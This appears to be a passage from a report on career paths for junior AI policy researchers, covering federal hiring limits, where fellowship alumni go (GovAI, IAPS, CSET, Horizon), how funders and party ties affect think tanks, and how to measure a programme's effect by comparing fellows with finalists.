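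Agencies have also changed how they choose people. Georgetown University's *Federal Hiring Is Changing* (2025) told graduate students to expect more emphasis on skills and faster decisions. By May 2026, job announcements set out much more precisely what an applicant must be able to do, according to Morehouse College's *The ‘low-hire, low-fire’ era* (2026), which adds that applicants in 2024 had often waited six months and heard nothing. Both pieces were advice for the institutions' own students, and neither gives figures on whether hiring has become faster. A think-tank researcher can prepare by keeping a record of specific work, such as a dataset built or a briefing given, and matching it to the announcement.

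### Which routes remain open in late 2026

The freeze always exempted some jobs that matter for AI policy. Government Executive (2025) lists national security jobs, political appointees and the Executive Office of the President, which includes the NSC and the White House technology office. However, the Defense Department kept its own partial civilian freeze. Sponsors and appointed managers have therefore become more important, because they can help people get the jobs that the limits affected least. People without such contacts, or with ties to the party out of power, have lost more than others.

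IPA assignments and placement fellowships remain available, as Goldstein's posting and Horizon's 2027 recruitment show. Both let an agency get help without adding a permanent employee, which should appeal to an office that has lost staff. But such an office may have nobody left to supervise a newcomer, and a temporary posting is less likely to become a permanent job while hiring is tight.

The executive branch's hiring limits don't apply to Congress. Members first elected in November 2026 take office in January 2027 and have to hire an entire staff, so the weeks around the new year are a good time to look for a job there. Applicants will be competing with departing members' staff, who already know how an office runs.

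Former officials now also compete for jobs outside government. Georgetown set up a fellowship for technology experts who had left federal service, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Georgetown leverages ex-fed tech experts with new fellowship program* (2025). CNAS chose a former State Department adviser as its new senior fellow. A think tank that can hire someone with three years at the State Department has less need to promote an assistant who has never worked in government.

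State and local government may be the most neglected option. Overmann, speaking for Georgetown, told Nextgov/FCW that students' routes into federal service were limited or might not exist, but that states and cities had openings. Such a job offers fewer contacts in Washington, but it lets a researcher clear documents, deal with a budget and see what happens to a policy after it is signed, experience that is hard to get at a think tank.

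## Where alumni go

The few counts available suggest that junior AI policy researchers most often move to another think tank or nonprofit, and less often straight into government. But most of these counts cover fellowships lasting a few months. Think tanks publish very little about where their salaried assistants and analysts go next. When they mention former staff, they usually name the best-known employers without saying how many people went to each.

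### Lists of employers

GovAI has one of the longest lists of places its fellows have gone. It includes the Commerce Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), as well as CSIS, CNAS, RAND, the Heritage Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The list would be accurate even if only one fellow had gone to each and most of the others had left AI policy.

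Some of GovAI's fellows had already worked in government, so the list could include people who went back to an old department. A notice for GovAI's US policy course is even less useful for counting alumni's later jobs, because it lists places where "alumni, affiliates, and staff" have worked, which could include jobs they held before they were involved with GovAI.

RAND doesn't appear to publish a comparable list for people who leave its AI centre.

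Around early 2022, CSET reported that it had employed 95 staff and 78 students since it opened, and that 19 former staff and students had gone into public service. It had 53 full-time staff at the time, so roughly 42 staff had left. Depending on how many students had also left, the 19 would be between 16% and 45% of everyone who had left. This range assumes that both staff figures count the same kinds of employee.

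The total also combines people at very different career stages. It presumably includes Jason Matheny, the founding director, and students who worked there for a semester. Students make up much of the turnover. CSET (2023) reported 41 new colleagues that year, including 23 student assistants and 10 full-time employees.

CSET's website lists alumni separately from current staff and students. A useful count of their later jobs would group them by the role they held at CSET, so that senior fellows' appointments didn't make analysts' prospects look better than they are. CSET's annual report for 2025 describes its research, events and press coverage, but has no section on what former staff do.

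### What twelve fellows did next

IAPS has published the next steps of all twelve people in its first fellowship cohort, which finished in October 2024. The page is undated, but it describes the opening of applications in 2025 as still to come, so it was probably written within a few months of the fellowship.

The table puts each fellow in one category, based on their main new position or, if IAPS mentions no change, their existing one. It relies entirely on IAPS's descriptions and doesn't track later careers. Some entries are plans that may have fallen through.

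| Fellow | Background | Next step | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Chung | US government analyst, then doctoral student | RAND fellowship (planned) alongside the doctorate | Graduate study |
| Christopher Covino | Contractor at the US cybersecurity agency | Same work, plus part-time advice to IAPS | Government, no change |
| Sumaya Nur Adan | Adviser to the UK's technology department | Oxford research affiliation and a project with IAPS (planned) | University |
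| Romeo Dean | Master's student in computer science | AI Futures Project, after graduating (planned) | Think tank or nonprofit |
| Rida Fayyaz | Technical project manager, including at Tesla and Apple | Responsible AI manager at Microsoft | Company |
| Vinay Hiremath | Software engineer | GovAI in London | Think tank or nonprofit |
| Amin Oueslati | McKinsey consultant | The Future Society in Berlin | Think tank or nonprofit |
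| Ulysse Richard | UN disarmament consultant and master's student | Same work and degree | International organisation, no change |
| Jonathan Schmidt | Master's degree and some policy research | The Future Society in Brussels | Think tank or nonprofit |
| Tereza Zoumpalova | Master's degree and internships | The Future Society in Paris | Think tank or nonprofit |
| Jamie Bernardi | Co-founder of a training organisation, former GovAI fellow | Looking for a role in UK AI policy | Not settled |
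| Tao Burga | New bachelor's graduate | Institute for Progress (non-resident), New York University and a CNAS project | Think tank or nonprofit |

Six of the twelve went or planned to go to a think tank or policy nonprofit, and one joined a company. None of the next steps was a new government job. Three fellows already had roles at the US cybersecurity agency, in the British government and at the United Nations, so a list in GovAI's style could still have included those employers.

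The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, hired three people, all of whom had worked on its projects during the fellowship. Applicants therefore have good reason to care which organisation hosts or supervises a project, as well as which one runs the fellowship.

Only five of the fellows (Dean, Richard, Schmidt, Zoumpalova and Burga) look like junior researchers, meaning they were students or had mainly studied and done short research jobs or internships. Four of the five went to think tanks or nonprofits, while the seven more experienced fellows went to a wider range of places. The cohort is so small that one fellow choosing differently would change any of the shares by eight percentage points, so the results may not hold for later cohorts or other programmes.

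### A dataset of 647 profiles

The largest count, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers nine fellowships. Clay checked 647 LinkedIn profiles by hand and recorded who had done more than one fellowship. The table shows the overall result and the results for five of the nine programmes. ERA is a British research fellowship on AI risks, and Talos is a European programme that focuses on placements.

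| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

About one in five of the 647 people did another fellowship, and 13 did one both before and afterwards. GovAI's share is close to the average. ERA's alumni were about twice as likely as GovAI's to do another fellowship afterwards, so ERA may serve partly as a step towards other programmes.

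Clay chose programmes that should be able to lead directly to a job, and doubts that it is efficient for more than a tenth of their alumni to go on to another programme. A reader replied that a fellowship is partly paid time for changing careers, and that some people need six months rather than three. That seems a fair reason to do a second fellowship, but someone who has done three and still has no job offer may be improving more at winning fellowships than at policy work.

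A second fellowship can also lead quickly to a job. GovAI's *Michael Bennett* (2026) describes a political philosopher who left academia after a decade, did a fellowship at SPAR, another programme, in 2025 and then spent the winter of 2026 as a GovAI fellow. Bennett now manages GovAI's London fellows. This is a job in AI governance, but it is also an example of a growing training programme hiring one of its own graduates.

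The dataset has several weaknesses as a guide to policy careers. A third of the profiles come from MATS, which mostly trains technical researchers. Clay included people who were still doing their fellowships, so the 11.1% figure for going on to another fellowship is too low for those who had finished. The method also misses anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay warns that people tend to leave out less competitive programmes.

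Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Clay counts nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but only four IAPS fellows with any other fellowship. The dataset also shows no IAPS fellow doing another fellowship afterwards, although Chung planned to do RAND's. Chung may have changed plans, or Clay may not have counted RAND's programme.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This is much weaker evidence than the fellowship counts, because Clay produced the estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide who qualified. When a reader asked for the definition, Clay said there was no formal one and described the method as "eyeballing it a bit".

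### What GovAI and Horizon count as staying

GovAI's own figure, from its annual report for 2025, is lower and probably more informative. About 60% of its alumni had settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including parts of AI safety outside governance.

The 60% figure can't include anyone from 2025, because GovAI wrote the report at the start of 2026, when even the fellows who had started in January 2025 hadn't been out for a year. The figure describes earlier, smaller cohorts. It also includes no one-year results for Washington, where GovAI's first fellowship began in October 2025. Applicants to the Washington programme have reason to be careful about relying on it, since the jobs nearby are different and federal hiring has been difficult.

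The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports a higher rate. According to its July 2026 notice, which Binghamton University reproduces, over 90% of alumni moved into full-time roles "in policy and government". A year earlier, its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* also put the figure at over 90%, or 100% including graduate programmes. Its January 2026 job notice, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, referred only to "a large majority".

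An older, undated profile, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reported that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy and public service. Horizon had then placed just over 50 people, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. By January 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80. A perfect record is hard to keep as a programme grows, so the change in wording is not alarming.

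Horizon's 90% figure counts alumni who stay in policy, whether or not they have ever worked in government. A junior fellow might spend six months at the Foundation for American Innovation, take a permanent job there and still be counted. This matters most for junior fellows, because Horizon places them only at think tanks. Horizon's notices give one figure for all fellows, including those who arrived with a doctorate or several years of experience.

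Horizon's 90% and GovAI's 60% also don't show which program does better, because they measure different outcomes. Horizon counts any full-time policy role and gives no follow-up date, so a job that lasted four months could qualify. GovAI counts only longer-term roles in AI governance and checks a year later. Horizon would count a fellow who went on to work on drug approvals for a Senate committee, but GovAI would not.

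### Government, think tanks and other destinations

**Other think tanks and nonprofits** probably take the most people. They account for half of the IAPS cohort, and Clay's rough data also support this. The work is similar, and these employers know each other and can often hire faster than a federal agency. Some people stay where they trained. GovAI gave three former research scholars, Matthew van der Merwe, Sophie Williams and John Halstead, longer-term posts as research fellows, and Halstead now leads its threat modelling team.

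When alumni move from one think tank to another, the organisations benefit from hiring people who already know the subject. But if the aim is to bring expertise into government, these moves haven't yet achieved it, however useful the research is. A count that treats all policy jobs as equal would hide the difference between think tank and government jobs.

Some alumni go into **government**. GovAI's fellows and scholars have joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and alumni have also gone to the US Senate. But these jobs vary widely. GovAI has also seconded staff to the UK's technology department, and they may be listed as having government experience while still employed by GovAI. People in permanent posts, six-month placements and consulting contracts also differ in how likely they are to still be there in three years.

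The CSET total is the only one of these figures that covers salaried think-tank staff, and it dates from more than four years ago, well before the 2025 federal hiring freeze. Nobody seems to have published a similar number for research assistants at CNAS or CSIS, whose jobs most closely match the usual idea of a junior think-tank role.

Graduate study is hard to classify. Horizon leaves it out of the 90% but includes it to reach 100%, while GovAI counts graduate students among the 40% who haven't settled into a longer-term role. A research assistant who starts a doctorate on AI policy may well have made a good choice, since a doctorate helps with senior think-tank jobs. But the result won't be clear for several years, so it makes sense to report students separately until then.

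**New organisations** attract attention because a founder can create jobs for other people. GovAI says its alumni include the founders of several nonprofits and companies, but doesn't give their number or say how many of the organisations survived. Alumni may also have founded their organisations before the fellowship. Jamie Bernardi of the IAPS cohort, for example, co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI, before joining. IAPS makes this clear, but a short list of "alumni who founded organisations" might easily omit it.

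### Jobs at AI companies

People disagree most about alumni who join AI companies. GovAI lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among its alumni's employers, and one of its research scholars went to Microsoft in 2025. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the alumni in the dataset, about 30 people, worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams, so the share including safety teams must be higher. It is unclear how many of the 30 had trained in policy.

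Some see these moves as a loss to public service. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, describes expertise and staffing as "uncomfortably scarce" in the institutions that have to deal with AI, especially government bodies. Founders Pledge points out that government hires slowly and pays scientists and technologists much less than the private sector. If a company hires someone whom a donor paid to train for public service, the company benefits from the donor's money and may even use that person's knowledge of government to oppose regulation.

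People who worry that advanced AI is dangerous have a further objection: a fellowship that teaches people about the dangers could end up supplying staff who increase them. A reader of Clay's post called it critical to know how many alumni worked for the companies "creating the risks", and how many of those were now helping to make the models more capable.

The case for joining an AI company is that companies make many of the decisions AI policy is about. They choose which dangerous abilities to test for, which safeguards to use and when to release a model. GovAI spent part of 2025 advising companies on their safety frameworks, the documents where they set out how much risk they will accept and how they will stay below that level. An employee can see test results that an outside researcher can't, and can object before the company decides.

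Companies also need people who understand regulation. GovAI expected much of its risk research in 2026 to address how companies could comply with new requirements in California, New York and the European Union. Someone inside the companies has to do that work, and a former policy researcher may take it more seriously than a lawyer looking for the minimum the law requires. GovAI's mission is to help decision-makers in industry as well as government, so such a job is a success by its own standard.

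The job probably matters more than the employer. A person who sets the conditions for releasing a model is much more clearly doing policy work than one who lobbies legislators or improves a product. Alumni lists seldom give enough detail to tell these jobs apart. They also don't show whether managers listen to the person, and confidentiality may keep outsiders from finding out.

Whether a move to industry is a loss for government also depends on where the person came from. Rida Fayyaz came to the IAPS fellowship from the technology industry, spent three months studying safeguards for AI agents, and later joined Microsoft, so government lost nobody. A Commerce Department official who did the same fellowship and then joined OpenAI would be a clearer loss, at least until that person returned to government.

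### What a good record would contain

A proper record of outcomes would include everyone who started the job or programme, even those who dropped out or could not be traced. Leaving them out can change the result a great deal. GovAI had about 36 seasonal fellows in 2024, judging by its statement that 81 in 2025 was an increase of 125%. Suppose it traced 25 of them and found 15 in longer-term AI governance roles. It could truthfully report 60% of those it traced, but those 15 would be only 42% of the cohort.

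GovAI doesn't say how many people its 60% figure covers. Even the size of a cohort can be uncertain. The same annual report gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 81 in one place and 74 in another, without explaining the difference.

The record would also cover everyone at the same intervals, perhaps one, three and five years after they left. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes an alum named Claire who pursued work with the United Nations and the US government after the fellowship, then became a research scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Depending on the date, she could count as a success for public service, think tanks or industry.

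To track where alumni go, a programme would have to use fixed categories, with separate ones for government, think tanks and nonprofits, AI companies, graduate study, other work and people who couldn't be found. It would also record the job each person held before, the level of the post they left, and whether the new one was permanent. Jobs at AI companies would need to be divided into safety, policy and product work. The programme could publish all this as totals without naming anybody.

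Researchers have already followed people in this way for other programmes. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* describes a Harvard project that followed the careers of more than 2,000 applicants to four US fellowships, including finalists who didn't become fellows, for up to eight years after the programme began. The outcomes in the lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) include holding a government job, holding any job and being a student. A think tank with a few dozen former assistants could easily record the same outcomes in a spreadsheet.

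GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of what alumni did after its programmes. It plans to use the database to improve its outreach, selection and career support, but hasn't promised to publish totals from it.

Applicants can ask an employer who the last five people in the job were, then look up where they work now. Five people are too few to give a reliable rate, but they held the same job under similar conditions, so they are a better guide than the most impressive names among several hundred alumni. An employer that can't say where any of them went probably hasn't thought much about helping junior staff move on.

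## How funders and party ties affect the training

Most junior researchers never meet the donor or client who pays their salary, but the funding affects which jobs exist and how long they last. A well-known donor can also change how a future employer reads a researcher's CV. Public grant records show fairly well who paid for what. Evidence on how funders affect individual researchers is much weaker and comes mainly from press reports, the organisations' replies and a few personal accounts.

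### How the money arrives

A general grant leaves the think tank free to choose its topics. CSET began with one in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. An analyst paid from a grant like this can change projects without needing a new source of salary.

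A project grant pays for a particular piece of work. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page lists $3 million over three years, awarded in March 2022, for CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* lists a much smaller one from 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $101,187 over 18 months for a working group on the risks of military AI. That is about $67,000 a year, little more than one research assistant's salary before benefits. A junior researcher hired on a project grant usually arrives after the donor and the programme director have agreed on the topic.

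The client sets the research question under a government contract, such as RAND's work for the Air Force. Horizon instead funds individual fellows, and their hosts direct the work, so a donor who wanted to influence policy through Horizon would care most about who becomes a fellow.

The table shows some of the main grants to three of these organisations. The figures come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages, including *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*; foundation tax filings that Granted AI has collected; and Bordelon's 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

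| Recipient | Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | 2019 | $55 million | Founding the centre |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $42 million | Renewal |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |
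| RAND | Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme and research fund |
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows |
| Horizon | Good Ventures | 2023 | $11.8 million | General support |

CSET depended heavily on one donor. Its report for 2023 groups donors into bands by amount given. Open Philanthropy is the only donor above $100 million, and the Musk, NobleReach and Hewlett foundations come next at $1 million to $6 million each. Even if every other donor gave the maximum for its band, Open Philanthropy supplied over 80% of the total. CSET planned to diversify its funding in 2024, but Hewlett's grant that October was only $275,000 for a year.

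Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend a 2024 grant of $2.5 million, and he chose a technology policy training programme and a research fund.

Moskovitz and Tuna also run Good Ventures, so both Horizon grants in the table came from the same couple. Horizon's more recent money is harder to trace. In 2024 it received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable, a database of grants. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, accounts that let people give without their names appearing in public filings.

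GovAI's notice for its Washington fellowship names no funders. American foundations have to list their grants in public tax filings, so an applicant can look for GovAI there or ask at the interview.

### What reporters showed in 2023, and what they inferred

Bordelon argued that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon and several think tanks to fill Washington with people who shared its worries about AI. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out rationally how to do the most good. Many of them think advanced AI could destroy humanity.

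Much of the article rests on documents or on facts that the organisations confirmed. Horizon was paying fellows who worked on AI or biosecurity for three senators leading on AI legislation. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, had written a licensing proposal and reported sharing it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND confirmed this and added that Alstott had asked people to keep the draft private because it wasn't final.

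Bordelon also documented ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended RAND's 2024 grant, sat on Anthropic's board.

In an August 2022 description of the fellowship, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Horizon's own page about the fellowship later left out the sentence on shared interests. The 2022 wording is some evidence that a candidate's priorities mattered at the start, though it doesn't show how much weight selectors gave them.

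The claim that fellows bent policy towards their donors' wishes was an inference. Open Philanthropy promised on its website that fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. But Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Senator Martin Heinrich's said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on licensing.

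Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. That objection doesn't require proof that anyone changed a bill. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, went further and called the influence covert, but Bordelon had found several of the placements on Horizon's website.

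Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that Horizon didn't pursue policy goals, test applicants' beliefs about AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. He didn't tell Bordelon what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said Horizon would refuse money from donors who wanted the fellowship to produce specific policy outcomes. Under that rule, Horizon could probably still accept money from a donor who only wants more people in government who take AI risk seriously.

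Both Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund fellows in Congress. But Horizon has given money to both organizations, according to Impala, another grants database, so they are less independent of Horizon than the comparison suggests. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were also helping to pay AI staff in Congress, through a science nonprofit. An applicant who wants outside money for a year in government will struggle to find a funder that nobody could object to.

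In December 2023 Politico also reported that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, including rules requiring developers of powerful systems to report to the government. According to Best of AI, the story relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Liberty Nation quotes the researcher as saying that RAND had become an "influence operation" by proposing the main provisions itself. RAND had already told Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon that its guidelines stop funders from influencing its analysis.

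The recording is good evidence that RAND took part, but weaker evidence that donors were behind the proposals. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology in the Biden White House and could have held the same views without the grants. A think tank exists to get its ideas adopted, and a junior researcher who saw how RAND did it would have learned a lot.

### How the criticism has changed since

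The 2023 critics mostly worried that focusing on distant catastrophes would distract from present harms such as bias and threats to privacy. Later criticism has come more from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed to two Horizon fellows who had worked on export controls, a policy many effective altruists support, and then received offers to stay in government, though Horizon would count both fellows as successes.

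The article also included details in Horizon's favor. Nine fellows had gone to Republican offices in Congress and six to Democratic ones, and the Heritage Foundation had also hosted fellows. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows doubted effective altruism, and some had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism" and an under secretary who called the ideology dangerous. The same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) accused organisations that warn about AI of relying on money from Anthropic's allies.

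That accusation may become harder to answer. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also ties the next wave of AI safety funding to companies' share listings. More money could create many junior jobs, but some of the people hired would study how to regulate the company whose shares fund their work. They would need a good answer when congressional aides asked about it.

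### Which findings a junior can publish

Donors probably influence which questions get studied more than they influence the answers. A foundation that cares about catastrophic risk can fund five positions on it without editing any of the resulting work. Someone who would rather study how a city uses AI to allocate housing may find few openings at the same think tanks, and may gradually move towards catastrophic risk because it has more jobs.

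CSET's publications suggest that a think tank with a dominant donor still has some freedom in what it studies and concludes. CSET studied harms that AI was already causing, and its survey of more than 400 AI researchers led it to question the popular belief that computing power is all that limits progress. However, CSET chose these examples for its own annual report, and outsiders cannot see the proposals it rejected.

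Managers can also push for particular conclusions. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who has held part-time think-tank posts and wrote a book about think tanks, *The Ideas Industry*, found the discussions there as serious as those at a university. But at least once, he felt that a boss was trying to "reverse-engineer" a report by starting with the conclusion and making sure the analysis agreed.

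Drezner had an academic career to fall back on, but a research assistant in the same position depends on the boss for a reference. The assistant may not realise anything unusual is happening, since supervisors are supposed to question a junior's analysis. One warning sign is a boss who asks for new evidence only when the result is unwelcome. Outside reviewers help because they don't work for the boss, but they see only the draft the boss lets through. Before accepting a job, an applicant could ask for an example of a paper whose findings surprised whoever commissioned it.

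Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worries about a slower effect. Speaking about effective altruism at universities, he told Bordelon that reaching students early was a smart move because their views "get locked in place for a long time". The same could apply to people in their first job.

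No study seems to have measured junior researchers' opinions before and after such a job. The sceptical Horizon fellows show that junior staff don't always adopt the views around them, and people who already worried about AI were more likely to apply. GovAI's "team fit" criterion leaves room for disagreement about policy but will put off anyone who thinks advanced AI is hype. Fellows may therefore hear less from such people than they would in a government office. They can easily make up for some of this by reading their employer's best critics.

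### Anna Puglisi and the letters from BGI

Companies described in a report can also put legal pressure on its author. Anna Puglisi, formerly the US government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, wrote a report as a senior fellow at CSET on Chinese state support for the genetics company BGI and a related company, MGI. CSET published it in May 2024, after Puglisi had left. In June, BGI's American lawyers accused Puglisi of defamation and demanded a retraction, and MGI's lawyers sent their own letter in July (Puglisi, 2024, *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*).

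Puglisi testified that the report had passed five peer reviewers and a fact-check but met "scathing opposition" inside CSET. Colleagues called some of its points a "dog-whistle". Someone also asked for the removal of a passage on the weaknesses of Western financial data, which other CSET papers use. Puglisi found the internal comments remarkably similar to the companies' later complaints.

National Review's *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm's Threats* (2024) reports the reply of Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director. He said that the reviews are difficult but essential for this kind of work, and that CSET and Georgetown stood fully behind the report. BGI denied that the Chinese government controls it. Neither company had sued by late September 2024.

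CSET did publish the report, so its critics inside the centre didn't have a veto. Harsh comments from colleagues are also useful if they expose a weak point before a company's lawyers find it. Puglisi's complaint about the data is more worrying, because a researcher who calls colleagues' sources unreliable is asking those colleagues to approve the criticism.

The legal dispute was about what counted as support. Puglisi said Georgetown had refused to indemnify her, which could include paying for a lawyer she chose. Murdick said she had declined Georgetown's standing offer to have the university's lawyers represent her if anyone sued. Both accounts can be true. Even if a university's lawyers are good, the university might want to settle a case that the author wants to fight, or the reverse.

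Puglisi could hire a lawyer and had a new post at Stanford's Hoover Institution. An assistant earning $60,000 a year would find the same letter much more frightening. Junior staff do work on papers about companies that might send one, and CSET's study of China's military suppliers is an example.

Before publishing anything similar, a junior researcher should get written confirmation of who would pay for a lawyer, who would choose one, and whether the protection continues after they leave. Murdick's offer covered any litigation over Puglisi's research at Georgetown, even though Puglisi had left. A Horizon fellow has two organisations to ask, and each might assume the other is responsible.

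### When the White House changes hands

A think tank's party label matters most for jobs where political appointees or members of Congress do the hiring. Experience at the Heritage Foundation helps candidates when a Republican administration is hiring and can rule them out under a Democratic one. Experience at a left-leaning think tank has the opposite effect. A junior researcher can't time this well. Someone who starts a two-year role in mid-2027 will be looking for work in mid-2029, a few months after the next presidential term begins.

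A partisan label can be worth accepting for someone who firmly supports one party. That person may get closer to the party's future officials at a partisan think tank than anywhere else, and will have allies when the party wins. The label is riskier for people who want a career in the civil service or haven't made up their minds about politics.

Non-partisan think tanks avoid some of this risk, but their donors and leaders can still give them a political reputation. RAND describes itself as non-partisan, yet Politico tied it to a Democratic president's executive order. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, so the administration's attacks on the movement also work as attacks on political opponents. A Republican appointee might now ask a CSET or Horizon alum about the movement. There seems to be no public case of an agency rejecting a junior applicant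 for this reason, but agencies rarely explain rejections.

GovAI and Horizon both now emphasize political diversity. GovAI calls its Washington fellowship bipartisan and says it brings together people with different political backgrounds. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum". Horizon can cite its Republican hosts as evidence, though fellows don't always share their host senator's party. GovAI's notice gives no political breakdown, but it links to a page that shows who was in the previous cohort.

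## How much the job adds compared with other first steps

Think tanks and fellowships choose people who already look likely to do well, and some of those people would have had much the same career anyway. The success of their alumni, which these organizations like to cite as a sign that their training works, therefore doesn't by itself show how much the job adds. Finding that out requires comparing alumni with equally promising people who did something else.

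Nobody seems to have measured how much a junior job at an AI policy think tank adds compared with other first steps. The closest evidence comes from two Harvard studies of fellowships inside government. GovAI has asked its alumni how much it helped them, and career advisers have compared possible first jobs, mostly from interviews and their own judgement.

### Why a good alumni list proves little

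Part of alumni success comes from choosing able, motivated people, which researchers call a selection effect. This effect is probably large at GovAI, which accepts well under 1% of applications and tests for clear writing, good judgement and interest in AI policy, all of which later employers also look for. Many fellows would still get good jobs if GovAI taught them nothing.

How much the job or fellowship adds depends on what the same person would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but people who almost got a place are a reasonable stand-in. In an invented example, a fellowship receives 1,000 applications, interviews 40 finalists and accepts 20 of them. A year after the fellowship ends, its organizers check who works in AI policy.

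| Group (invented figures) | People | Working in AI policy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Finalists who narrowly missed a place | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Everyone else who applied | 960 | 48 | 5% |

Of the 20 fellows, 12 (60%) work in AI policy. If the fellows would otherwise have done as well as the finalists, nine would have reached AI policy anyway, and the fellowship added three people, or 15 percentage points. Comparing the fellows with people turned down before the interview makes the fellowship look much more effective, because the fellows' rate is 12 times as high.

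Even that could overstate what the fellowship adds, because the fellows presumably did better at interview, and whatever impressed the interviewers may also have impressed employers a year later. It could also understate the benefit, because some of the nine successful finalists may have gone to a rival fellowship. The comparison would then show how much better this programme is than its rival, which would help an applicant with both offers but not a donor deciding whether to fund any training at all.

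With 20 people in each group, a difference of three people could easily be luck. A study would need about 170 fellows and 170 finalists to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. GovAI could reach that number in about two years. A think tank that hires one or two assistants a year could not, so several would have to pool their records.

### What Harvard found about fellows and finalists

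The best study of this kind is the Harvard project on people who applied for public-service fellowships. The People Lab summarised it in a policy brief in April 2025, and Brenda Sciepura, Alec Wall and Elizabeth Linos published the full paper in *Public Administration Review* that July.

The study followed 2,141 applicants in 17 cohorts across four American programmes: Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which the federal government has since closed. The programmes place early-career people in federal, state and local agencies for 18 to 24 months, according to The People Lab. The comparison group was made up of finalists who received no offer or never took up a placement. Job histories came from Revelio Labs, which compiles public professional profiles, and covered ten years before the application and up to nine years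 after it.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. In another invented example, 20% of future fellows and 15% of future finalists worked in government before they applied, and 70% and 35% did afterwards. The fellows' share rose by 50 percentage points and the finalists' by 20, so the estimated effect of the programme is 30 points. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give 35, because it would include the five-point lead that the fellows started with. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the programme hadn't existed.

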